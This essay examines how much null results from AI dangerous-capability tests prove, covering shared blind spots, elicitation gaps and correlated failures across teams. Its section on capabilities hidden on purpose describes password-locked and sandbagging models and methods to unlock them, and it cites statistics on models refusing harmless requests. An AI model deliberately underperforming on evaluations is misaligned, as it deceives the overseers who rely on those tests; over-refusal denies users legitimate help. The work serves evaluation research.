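In the running example, β is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.4. This equals the 40% chance of blindness after one null result, because both measure how often a miss is a shared miss. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ (β × miss probability), so better tests raise it even if β stays the same. With β at 0.4, the ceiling is 5 for tests that miss half of capable models and 25 for tests that miss one in ten.

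According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives an expected beta factor of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics that engineers have deliberately made diverse. If capability tests that each miss half the time had beta factors in that range, c would be between 0.25% and 2.5%, and the ceiling between 400 and 40. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a beta factor of up to 0.46 for the auditors in their example. They took that figure from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, and they warn that grading text is a different job from auditing.

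### How strong is strong enough?

Whether a ceiling of 5 or 40 matters depends on the decision. Kaur derives the required strength from the costs of the two possible mistakes, which are releasing an unsafe model and delaying a safe one. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat any model with the capability as unsafe to release. Release is then the better choice if

P(present) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(absent) × cost of a needless delay

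If an unsafe release costs L times as much as a needless delay, the odds that the capability is present have to fall to 1/L or lower. Null results divide the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, so the tests have to supply

required likelihood ratio = L × prior odds that the capability is present

Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, so the likelihood ratio must reach 100. If the test has to distinguish a given rate of harmful outputs from half that rate, and the prompts are approximately independent, this takes 915 clean benchmark prompts when the higher rate is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%. But if there is also a chance c of 1% or more that the whole benchmark is blind to the harm, no number of prompts is enough, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/c.

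The number of null results needed for a ratio above 100 rises abruptly near that limit. Suppose each test misses half of capable models when there is no shared blind spot. Seven null results are enough if c is zero, eight if c is 0.5%, and ten if c is 0.9%. If c is 1%, even a thousand would not be enough.

A lower starting probability relaxes the limit on c. If the capability has a 30% chance of being present, the required ratio is 100 × 3/7, or about 43, and c has to be below 2.3%. Tests with c = 0.2 can justify release at this cost ratio only if the prior odds were 1 to 20 or lower, which means the evaluators were at least 95% sure that the capability was absent before they ran any tests. Most of the case for release would then rest on whatever had made them so sure.

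### When clean results lower confidence

Software-reliability researchers Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that tests are independent, passing more of them can eventually reduce the assessor's confidence in the software. They study safety-critical software, such as the program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. In their work, a "failure" means that the software did the wrong thing. In a capability evaluation, the corresponding event is a model's success at a dangerous task, because that is what testers look for and hope not to see. A failure-free run of software tests therefore corresponds to a run of null results.

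Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe the tests with two unknown probabilities. The software fails on a given demand with probability x, and a failure is followed by another with probability λ. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so the probability of n clean results is 1 − x for any n. Software that fails on one demand in 5,000 would then have a 99.98% chance of passing any number of tests.

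The assessor does not need to know either number exactly. In the paper's examples, the assessor wants the failure probability to be below 1 in 10,000, starts out between 60% and 83% confident that it is, and allows a 5% chance of positive dependence between tests and a 5% chance of negative dependence. Many prior distributions fit those beliefs. Salako and Zhao report the lowest confidence that any of these distributions gives after n clean tests.

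As a run of tests without failure gets longer, confidence that the software is good at first rises almost as it would if the tests were independent. If there is any chance that the tests are positively dependent, confidence then rises more slowly, peaks and falls towards zero. Software with a tiny but real failure probability would eventually fail an informative test, so a very long run without failure is improbable even for good software. But if the software is poor and the tests are uninformative, a long run is just as probable as a short one. The tests might be uninformative because they are unrepresentatively easy or because the procedure for judging whether outputs are correct is faulty.

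The decline depends on the worst-case prior, which assigns the positively dependent tests to software that is slightly too unreliable and the informative tests to the rest. An assessor with the same stated beliefs could instead suppose that positive dependence is equally likely for reliable and unreliable software, and would then be much more confident. Salako and Zhao point out that the clean results don't rule out this worst case, so the assessor needs other evidence against it.

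Their second paper changes one assumption, and the decline disappears. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a reactor protection system simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Faultless software can pass any number of tests, so this explanation never becomes less plausible. Confidence rises and levels off at approximately

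θ ÷ (θ + φ)

where θ is the prior probability that the software is faultless and φ is the prior probability of positive dependence. This is the ceiling 1/c in another form. In the running example, the capability is absent with probability 0.7, and it is present but hidden by a blind spot with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The formula gives 0.7 ÷ 0.76, or 92.1%, which leaves the familiar 7.9%.

Whether evaluators should expect a plateau or a decline depends partly on what they mean by absence. If they mean a success rate of exactly zero, they should expect a plateau. If they mean a rate below some policy threshold, as in the formal test by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, and every model would occasionally succeed by luck, they should expect a decline, because a long enough run of failures would be a reason to doubt the test.

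With the threshold version, a few unwanted results can also increase confidence. Salako and Zhao find that confidence in software can climb towards certainty when a few failures are scattered among a great many successful tests, because perfectly dependent tests would all have had the same outcome. Similarly, an evaluator who can tolerate a success rate of 1% may learn more from two successes in 2,000 attempts than from none, since the two show that the test can register a success.

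Even a very small doubt about whether the tests are independent can matter. In one of their calculations, software passes 100,000 tests and the assessor wants an upper limit on its failure probability that holds with 99% confidence. If the tests are independent, the limit is 0.0047%. If the assessor starts with a 0.35% chance that the test results are positively dependent, the limit is 10%, more than 2,000 times as high. The calculation assumes that the software cannot be faultless.

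### Where a value for c could come from

An evaluator might leave c out of the calculation because it is hard to know, and rely only on the ten test results. But that sets c to zero, which is also a guess and an extreme one. To keep even half of the 1,024 that ten independent null results would give, an evaluator has to believe that the chance of a shared blind spot is below about 0.1%.

The likelihood ratio stays below the larger figure even if an evaluator thinks the tests are probably independent. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure of independence and gives the model with c = 0.2 a 10% chance of being right. The overall chance of a blind spot is then 2%, and ten null results have a likelihood ratio of about 48. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses the safety of particle physics experiments, similarly argues that anyone assessing a very unlikely catastrophe should include the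 chance that the safety argument itself is flawed. It adds that even readers who are 90% sure this advice is wrong should treat reported probabilities very differently.

Evaluators could also estimate c from how often similar careful work turns out to be mistaken. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this approach to the safety assessment of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. One physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The study starts from research that found flawed statistical results in one in 10 articles in two elite journals, and suggests a chance of one in 10 or one in 100 that the assessment was wrong. Nearly all of the upper bound on the risk then comes from that chance of error. If evaluators used those rates for c, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 10 or 100. The comparison is loose, since a statistical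 mistake in a paper need not overturn its conclusion, and a set of capability tests might be more or less error-prone than a journal article.

Rough inputs like this are normal in decisions about risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, notes that the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. It argues that when a choice is unavoidable, people have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. Model release is such a case, because delay is also a choice. Evaluators can at least show how much their conclusion depends on the estimate, as the table below does for an unlimited run of null results.

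| Chance that all tests are blind (c) | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Lowest possible chance present, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 17.6% |
| 20% | 5 | 7.9% |
| 5% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.04% |

Nobody can show that a safety argument is free of error, but that does not rule out every action, because the evidence required depends on the prior odds. *Probing the Improbable* discusses the example of dropping a pencil. There is no serious reason to think that this is dangerous, so the required likelihood ratio is far below 1 and no test is necessary. If a capability has a 30% chance of being present, the tests must provide evidence of its absence, and the value of c matters.

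Nuclear engineers estimate their counterpart of c partly from records of past failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsors a database of common-cause failures. Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory search power plant reports for equipment failures to include, and analysts use the entries to estimate the parameters of common-cause models. A similar database for AI would need cases in which several tests missed a capability that later turned out to be present.

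Evaluators can get a more direct estimate by running all the tests on positive controls and counting the controls that every test misses. If the tests together expose all of 20 controls, the 95% upper bound on the share they miss is 14%. At that bound, null results on a new model would favor absence by a likelihood ratio of at least 7. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 controls with no misses. These figures assume that the controls are independent and representative of the models under test. If evaluators make all 20 by fine-tuning the same base model, the effective number of controls is closer to one than to 20.

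## What if every test uses the same elicitation?

An evaluation team that builds a scaffold tends to run all its tasks through it, with the same instructions, tools and limits. Any fault in that setup affects every task. Ten tests run with one setup therefore share a single elicitation gap, which is the difference between what the tests drew out of the model and what better elicitation would draw out. Shared elicitation is easier to study than other possible blind spots, because researchers can rerun the same tasks on the same model with a better setup and compare the scores.

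### Ordinary reasons for a miss

Most of the known faults are mundane. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman notes that companies sometimes leave out crucial tools, and that models sometimes give up too early or put their answers in the wrong format. Users can fix such problems, so the published scores understate what they could get from the models. A scoring program that accepts only one answer format will mark correct solutions in other formats as failures throughout the suite.

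A model may also refuse. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), a suite of security tests from Meta, gave models harmless requests that sounded malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while a 70-billion-parameter version of Code Llama refused 70%. Evaluators who gave that model hacking tasks could easily record its refusals as inability. A common remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Redwood Research expects such training to remove a general aversion to harmful tasks if it includes some of those tasks.

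### Meta's exploit tests and Project Naptime

CyberSecEval 2 also tested whether language models could exploit software flaws, and its design was careful in several ways. Bhatt and colleagues at Meta generated small vulnerable programs at random, so that models could not have memorised the answers, and made sure that each had a solution. In the buffer-overflow tests, a model had to supply an input too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrote a neighbouring number. Overwriting the number earned 0.5 points, or 1 if the new value was in the required range. The researchers queried each model several times and averaged the scores. Most models scored 0 on these tests, and the researchers concluded that current models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense".

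Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) reran the tests at Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown security flaws. They objected to the way Meta had posed the tasks. Each model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, without reasoning first or trying out an input. Meta's prompt also left out the fact that the program contained a memory flaw to exploit.

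Their own framework, Project Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter for exact calculations, and a debugger for running the program and inspecting its memory. When the model reported success, the software checked the result automatically. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and every new attempt started afresh. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times per task, which separates the effect of better elicitation from the effect of more tries. These are the buffer-overflow scores:

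| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt with tools scored more than three times as high as the best of 20 attempts without them. In the reruns, every success with Meta's prompt earned only half credit, which a model could get by happening to produce an input of about the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off near 0.5 however often they repeated the prompt. Meta's setup therefore had a miss probability close to 1 for a complete solution by GPT-4 Turbo. A null result from it had a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it was almost no evidence that the model lacked the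 ability, and repeating the test 20 times added almost nothing.

The weaker models gained little from the tools at first. Then Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Even with the tools, the earlier tests had missed much of what the model could do.

On Meta's more advanced memory tests the gain was smaller, and part of it came from repairs to the tests. Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended and much easier way to crash some of the generated programs. On the corrected tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with Meta's prompt. The score rose to 0.26 when a more reliable tool detected the crashes, and to 0.32 with 20 attempts. With Naptime and 20 attempts it reached 0.55. The announcement's headline rise, from 0.24 to 0.76, comes from the uncorrected tests. GPT-4 Turbo's own score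 on those tests in Meta's paper was 0.16.

Naptime did not show that Meta's practical conclusion was wrong in 2024. Glazunov and Brand thought the tools still needed substantial progress to affect the daily work of security researchers, which includes finding where to look in a large system. Stein-Perlman criticizes Meta for reaching a true conclusion through reasoning that did not support it. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, published in August 2024, again used toy challenges and again found no breakthrough in exploitation. Willison reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that by November, Google's successor to Naptime had used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a real database program. With Meta's prompt, the same model had scored 0.02 in 20 attempts.

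These results are now out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking challenges, which run up to 12 hours, so the suite no longer has tasks long enough to show where these models would become less reliable. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish.

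### One model, two evaluators

Scores on other hacking tests rose just as sharply, but the reasons are less certain. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks in the InterCode-CTF benchmark. Other researchers, who gave their agent interactive tools, solved 72 of 100, and the paper's plain agents then saturated the benchmark. Newer models may account for much of that improvement, so the clearest evidence of elicitation's effect comes from two evaluators testing the same model.

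Stein-Perlman found such a case in a subset of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, an independent evaluation group, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's setup. The difference between evaluators was therefore 0.30, ten times the difference between models. If the threshold for concern had been 0.4, Anthropic's test would have given a null result for both models, while METR's would have put Sonnet 3.6 above the threshold.

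Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable to METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but the company hasn't explained why, so the 0.30 could also reflect other differences in test conditions. Scores also depend on how many attempts the model gets. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, and later about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

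### Budgets that cut off the longest tasks

Many evaluations also cap how many tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, a model may use on a task. McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, raised those caps to between 5 and 30 million tokens on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. They also let models summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space, and submit answers repeatedly. They drew on AISI's earlier hacking tests, which had still higher limits. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including those for hacking, advanced mathematics and command-line work. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million.

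Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first. AISI estimates that one of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an evaluator responds to repeated null results by adding longer and harder tasks under the same cap, the new tests are more likely to miss the capability.

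McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of large budgets, so a fixed cap can hide more of their ability with each generation. If evaluators use last year's model as a positive control to measure how often their setup misses a capability, and apply that rate to this year's model, they may overstate how strongly a null result counts as evidence of absence.

### Capabilities hidden on purpose

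Researchers discover natural elicitation failures only when somebody finds a better method, so they also create failures deliberately. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. These models are positive controls because the password shows that the capability is present, so researchers can test which methods find it without the password.

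Fine-tuning on good examples worked best. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's level but often left them far below their full ability, no matter how many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for biological, chemical and hacking abilities relied on examples from an earlier Claude, which weakens any conclusion from those tests.

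They also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model sees no examples but receives a reward for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability when some of the model's first attempts were good enough to earn a reward, but did worse when they were too poor, as on the mathematics problems. Imitating weak examples and learning from rewards can therefore both fail when nobody can supply good examples and the model starts badly. The two methods did not always fail together, and combining them often gave good results in fewer steps than rewards alone. Good examples would be hardest to find for a capability that exceeds the testers' own skill.

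*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal state as it runs. The test models included password-locked ones and others with a tougher lock called circuit-breaking. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked when the hidden skill was writing code. Evaluators who tried prompting and then steering on the coding tasks would have had two null results, even though the models had the skill.

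Le and colleagues then showed that the failure of steering was partly an elicitation failure itself. The usual method adds a fixed push to the model's internal state along some direction. Theirs replaces the state's position along that direction with the position it has when the model answers honestly:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

h is the list of numbers that encodes the model's state at one layer, v is the direction that separates locked from unlocked behaviour, and t\* is the honest position. In one model that Le and colleagues examined closely, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the position had moved about 61% of the way to t\*, then rose steeply. A push that stopped before that point would have appeared to have no effect. Their method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released,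 it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. None of the fixed edits they tried worked on the circuit-broken models, because that lock acts again each time the model processes its input.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by AISI researchers and colleagues, tested elicitation under more realistic conditions. One team built five models, two of them password-locked, and a second team tried to identify the locked ones. One locked model underperformed on many kinds of task and the other only on InterCode-CTF, where the password raised its score by 13 percentage points.

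| Elicitation method | Model locked on many tasks | Model locked only on hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, including 16 different system prompts | Smaller gains than two models that hid nothing | 8-point gain |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain |
| Training on one example of a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Almost no gain |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Full recovery | 35-point gain |

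Prompting and anti-refusal training both failed on the broadly locked model. Anti-refusal training and training on other tasks both failed on the narrowly locked one. Anti-refusal training may have failed on both models because it targets explicit refusals, while these models had learned to give weaker answers. The second team ran out of time before it could train the narrowly locked model on a hacking example, so the 35-point gain comes from a later check. Taylor and colleagues had only two locked models in that contest, both built from the same base model, and say they cannot estimate the methods' success rates.

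Training a model on the test task can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Training on a single example raised the score of one model that was hiding nothing by 10 points on hard science questions. This makes a null result more reassuring, because a model that still fails after such training has failed a more demanding test. A success is harder to interpret, unless the actor in question could do the same training, in which case the capability counts as present anyway.

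Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models with naturally hidden abilities. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. Researchers also reuse each other's models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden abilities, and tests its own method on two models from *The Elicitation Game*. Le and colleagues also did part of their testing on models from that paper. Several methods that succeed on the same few locked models give less assurance than the number of papers suggests.

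### Many papers with the same weaknesses

The same problem can occur in published research. *Frontier Lag* examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one available when the tests took place. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers do not give the date of their tests, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

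The setup is often unclear as well. Of the full-text papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Ten papers reporting that AI cannot do a task may all have tested dated models with basic prompts and no tools, and readers often can't check.

Small weaknesses can also combine. In the audit's illustration, nine features of a setup, such as tools and reasoning mode, each preserve 90% of a model's performance. If their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. Real effects overlap and can compensate for one another. The audit did not rerun any tests, so it does not show how many negative findings would change with a better setup. The papers also cover ordinary professional skills rather than dangerous capabilities. Their shared habits are still a reason to check the test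 setup in a dangerous-capability report before counting its null results.

### How much elicitation is enough?

Evaluators could keep improving their setup indefinitely, but the extra effort may eventually bring little. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but substantially raising the limit barely improved its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets helped unevenly on Cybench and did not help on a test of defensive security work, where the best agent used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some of its competitors.

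A score that stops rising may show that the model has reached its limit, but McFadyen and colleagues point out that poor memory management or a cap on the number of steps can also flatten the curve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in the range it tested on two simulated networks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing budget, so each tenfold increase gave about the same improvement. Evaluators may never find a budget that draws out everything the model can do, although every attacker's budget is limited too.

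That is why a red team only has to be better at elicitation than the attackers it stands in for, as in the earlier comparison of 100 contractors with lone-wolf terrorists. Joshua Clymer calls this human-bounding elicitation in the Redwood Research post. But if the attackers have a method that the team lacks, all of the team's tests could miss the same capability, even if the team has more skill, labour and computing budget.

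Clymer's argument applies to a stationary deployment, in which the model and its environment stay fixed. Scaffolds and training methods improve, so the developer has to rerun the tests periodically, using the same published research that attackers can read. Retesting works only while the model stays on secure servers, because the developer can't restrict it once the weights are public. The argument also doesn't cover a model that underperforms on purpose, a case that needs other evidence.

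Even a skilled red team can underestimate a model if the test withholds resources that attackers would have. Naptime's main additions to Meta's setup were a way to run Python and a debugger, which any competent programmer can get for free, so Meta's tests could not have set an upper limit on what even an ordinary attacker could do with the model. METR's higher RE-Bench score raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's setup, if the test conditions were comparable. Crowdsourced elicitation can also help, because when many people try different approaches, someone may find a trick that a stronger but smaller team overlooked.

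Evaluators can at least show how their computing budgets compare with those of attackers. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score across a range of budgets instead of at just one. The low end shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end shows what a wealthy group could do. If the score is still zero at the budget an attacker could afford, the null result is evidence about what that attacker could do, at least with the prompts and tools in the test. If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the results don't put a limit on what someone who spends more could achieve.

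## Do separate teams and separate task sets fail independently?

A second evaluation team would write different tasks and choose different tools, so it would be less likely to repeat the first team's omissions, such as leaving out a debugger. But multiplying the two teams' chances of missing a dangerous capability is valid only if a capable model that the first team misses is no more likely than other capable models to be missed by the second. In the 1980s, software engineers asked the same question about separately written programs, and two of them ran an experiment large enough to answer it.

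### Twenty-seven programs, one million inputs

Makers of aircraft controls and railway signals sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program. The versions run side by side, and a voting program takes the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions seldom fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently.

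In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson gave all the students the same specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. The cases differed for each version because a common set might have filtered the same mistakes out of all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been tested on several million cases.

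Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their published rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. Under the same assumption, three or more should have failed together on fewer than one input, but they did so on 704. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

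Students in Virginia and California made some of the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed on 71 of the million test inputs, and two California programs failed on all 71. One of those two failed on only 427 inputs in total, so by chance alone it would probably have failed on none of the 71. Some of the shared faults were simple misconceptions. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. The students also gave very similar answers when a questionnaire asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

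A single version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average. A majority vote among three versions still failed about 17 times less often, but it would have failed more than 600 times less often if the versions had failed independently.

### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the best-known advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the study. They argued that classroom programmers had used a casual process to write a small program, and that 200 acceptance tests were far too few. They believed a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare.

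In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson wrote that they could find no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. That group had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two versions fail on the same input, and a voting program compares only outputs. A NASA project, the closest thing to a rerun, produced 20 versions by a method much like UCLA's, and its researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected independence. Knight and Leveson also defended the students, noting that one programmer with more than ten years of professional experience had made faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with none.

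The two sides also disagreed about what makes programs diverse. UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the versions easier to compare but also more alike. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off when they adopt a standard benchmark, which makes their scores comparable but also means the same tasks can mislead all of them.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and later experiments suggest the size of the effect varies a great deal. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that a vote among three of the NASA versions cut failures only about 4-fold compared with one version, while a later flight-control experiment with better programs saw a cut of about 13-fold. Bishop thinks the missile program could be something of a worst case. It combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake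 in one condition shows up only when the other conditions are false. That depends on the input, so mistakes in all the versions tend to surface on the same inputs.

A long hacking task could hide abilities in a similar way. Suppose several teams each write an attack scenario that starts with mapping a network. A model that is poor at mapping but could write the exploit never reaches that stage, so all the teams record a null result for exploitation.

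### Why teams that share nothing still miss the same cases

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee gave a theoretical explanation that does not require the programmers to have anything in common. For any input, consider the share of all possible teams whose program would get it wrong. This share, written θ, varies from input to input, and the way it varies is called the difficulty function. Two teams that work separately fail independently on any given input, each with probability θ. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

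P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failure more likely than that.

In capability evaluations, a model that has the capability corresponds to an input, and a null result corresponds to a failure. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of capable model. Sensible prompting almost always reveals the first kind's ability, so only 10% of teams miss it. The second kind needs a tool that few teams think to supply, so 90% miss it. The last column of the table replaces one of the two teams with an unusual team that always builds an elaborate toolkit. This team easily finds the second kind of model, but its toolkit usually interferes with the first kind's performance.

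| Kind of capable model | One ordinary team misses | Two ordinary teams both miss | An ordinary and an unusual team both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability easy to draw out | 10% | 1% | 9% |
| Ability needs an uncommon tool | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| Average | 50% | 41% | 9% |

Each team misses half of all capable models, so if their failures were independent, the chance that two teams both miss a capable model would be 25%. For two ordinary teams it is 41%, even though they have never communicated. Their two null results have a likelihood ratio of 2.4 instead of 4. The chance that ten ordinary teams all miss a capable model is about 17%, which gives a ratio of 5.7, compared with 1,024 under independence. The intraclass correlation between teams is 0.64 in this example, and all of it comes from the difference between the two kinds of model.

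In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that work in different ways. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative. Negative covariance is why the ordinary and unusual teams together do better than independence predicts, with a likelihood ratio of 11. Bishop describes a real case from an experiment on reactor protection software, in which two faulty functions never failed together because one erred only by giving 1 instead of 0 and the other only by giving 0 instead of 1.

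A second team adds the most when it finds different things difficult. Hiring people who have never met the first team does not ensure this, and neither do superficial changes to the work. For example, Bishop found that the programming language had little to do with how often versions of a program shared a fault.

### What AI evaluators share

Evaluation teams also share inputs, which can make their failures more correlated than task difficulty alone would. One is the threat model, which describes who might misuse an AI system and which steps they would have to complete. Evaluators derive their tasks from it. If several organisations use the same published threat model and it leaves out a route to harm, none of their tests will cover that route.

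Checking within each team is unlikely to catch such an omission. In a German experiment that Bishop reviews, three versions of a reactor shutdown program contained a total of 104 faults, 12 of them from the specification. Acceptance testing left 18 faults, 10 of them from the specification, so it removed most of the teams' own mistakes but very few of those that came from the specification. Knight and Leveson add that people who write test data probably tend to make the same errors as programmers, and a later study by Leveson and a colleague found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause coincident failures.

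Evaluators also reuse each other's tasks. Anthropic and METR both ran RE-Bench, for example, though with very different elicitation. Kaur measured the overlap between two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), which both contain harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Kaur concludes that the two sample "a narrow, partially redundant region" of possible attacks, so passing both is weaker evidence of safety than passing two independent benchmarks would be.

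Kaur's comparison with real user queries, described earlier, supports calling the benchmarks "narrow", but the evidence that they are "redundant" is weaker. By Kaur's measures of distance between whole sets of prompts, the benchmarks are about as far from each other as they are from ordinary messages, which would be odd if they were near-duplicates. The comparison also covers only the text of the prompts. To learn how often the benchmarks miss the same models, someone would have to run both on many models known to be unsafe and count how many pass both, as Knight and Leveson counted coincident failures.

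Separate teams may also miss the same capability because they use the same software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, as widely adopted. A fault in Inspect that cut off a model's output or hid an error message could lower scores at every organisation that uses it. *Time Horizon 1.1* also introduced a new task suite and new infrastructure for running it. When METR used these to re-estimate the abilities of 14 models, the results generally fell within the old margins of error, which is mildly reassuring about such faults. However, those margins were wide, and METR's own staff designed both versions.

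People who move among evaluators and AI companies can spread good methods, but also assumptions about which prompts and tools are enough. It is hard to judge how much this matters. The 27 programmers had varied backgrounds and did not work together, yet their failures coincided ten times as often as they would have if they were independent, so banning shared staff would not make evaluators independent.

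A developer may also give all outside evaluators the same few weeks before release, which is too little time for any of them to build an elaborate scaffold or write new month-long tasks. They may all depend on what the developer tells them about how it trained the model and what its internal tests found. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, shows how much these limits can matter.

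### When the hard tasks run out

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set chosen to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound. It did not have enough hard tasks ready to use.

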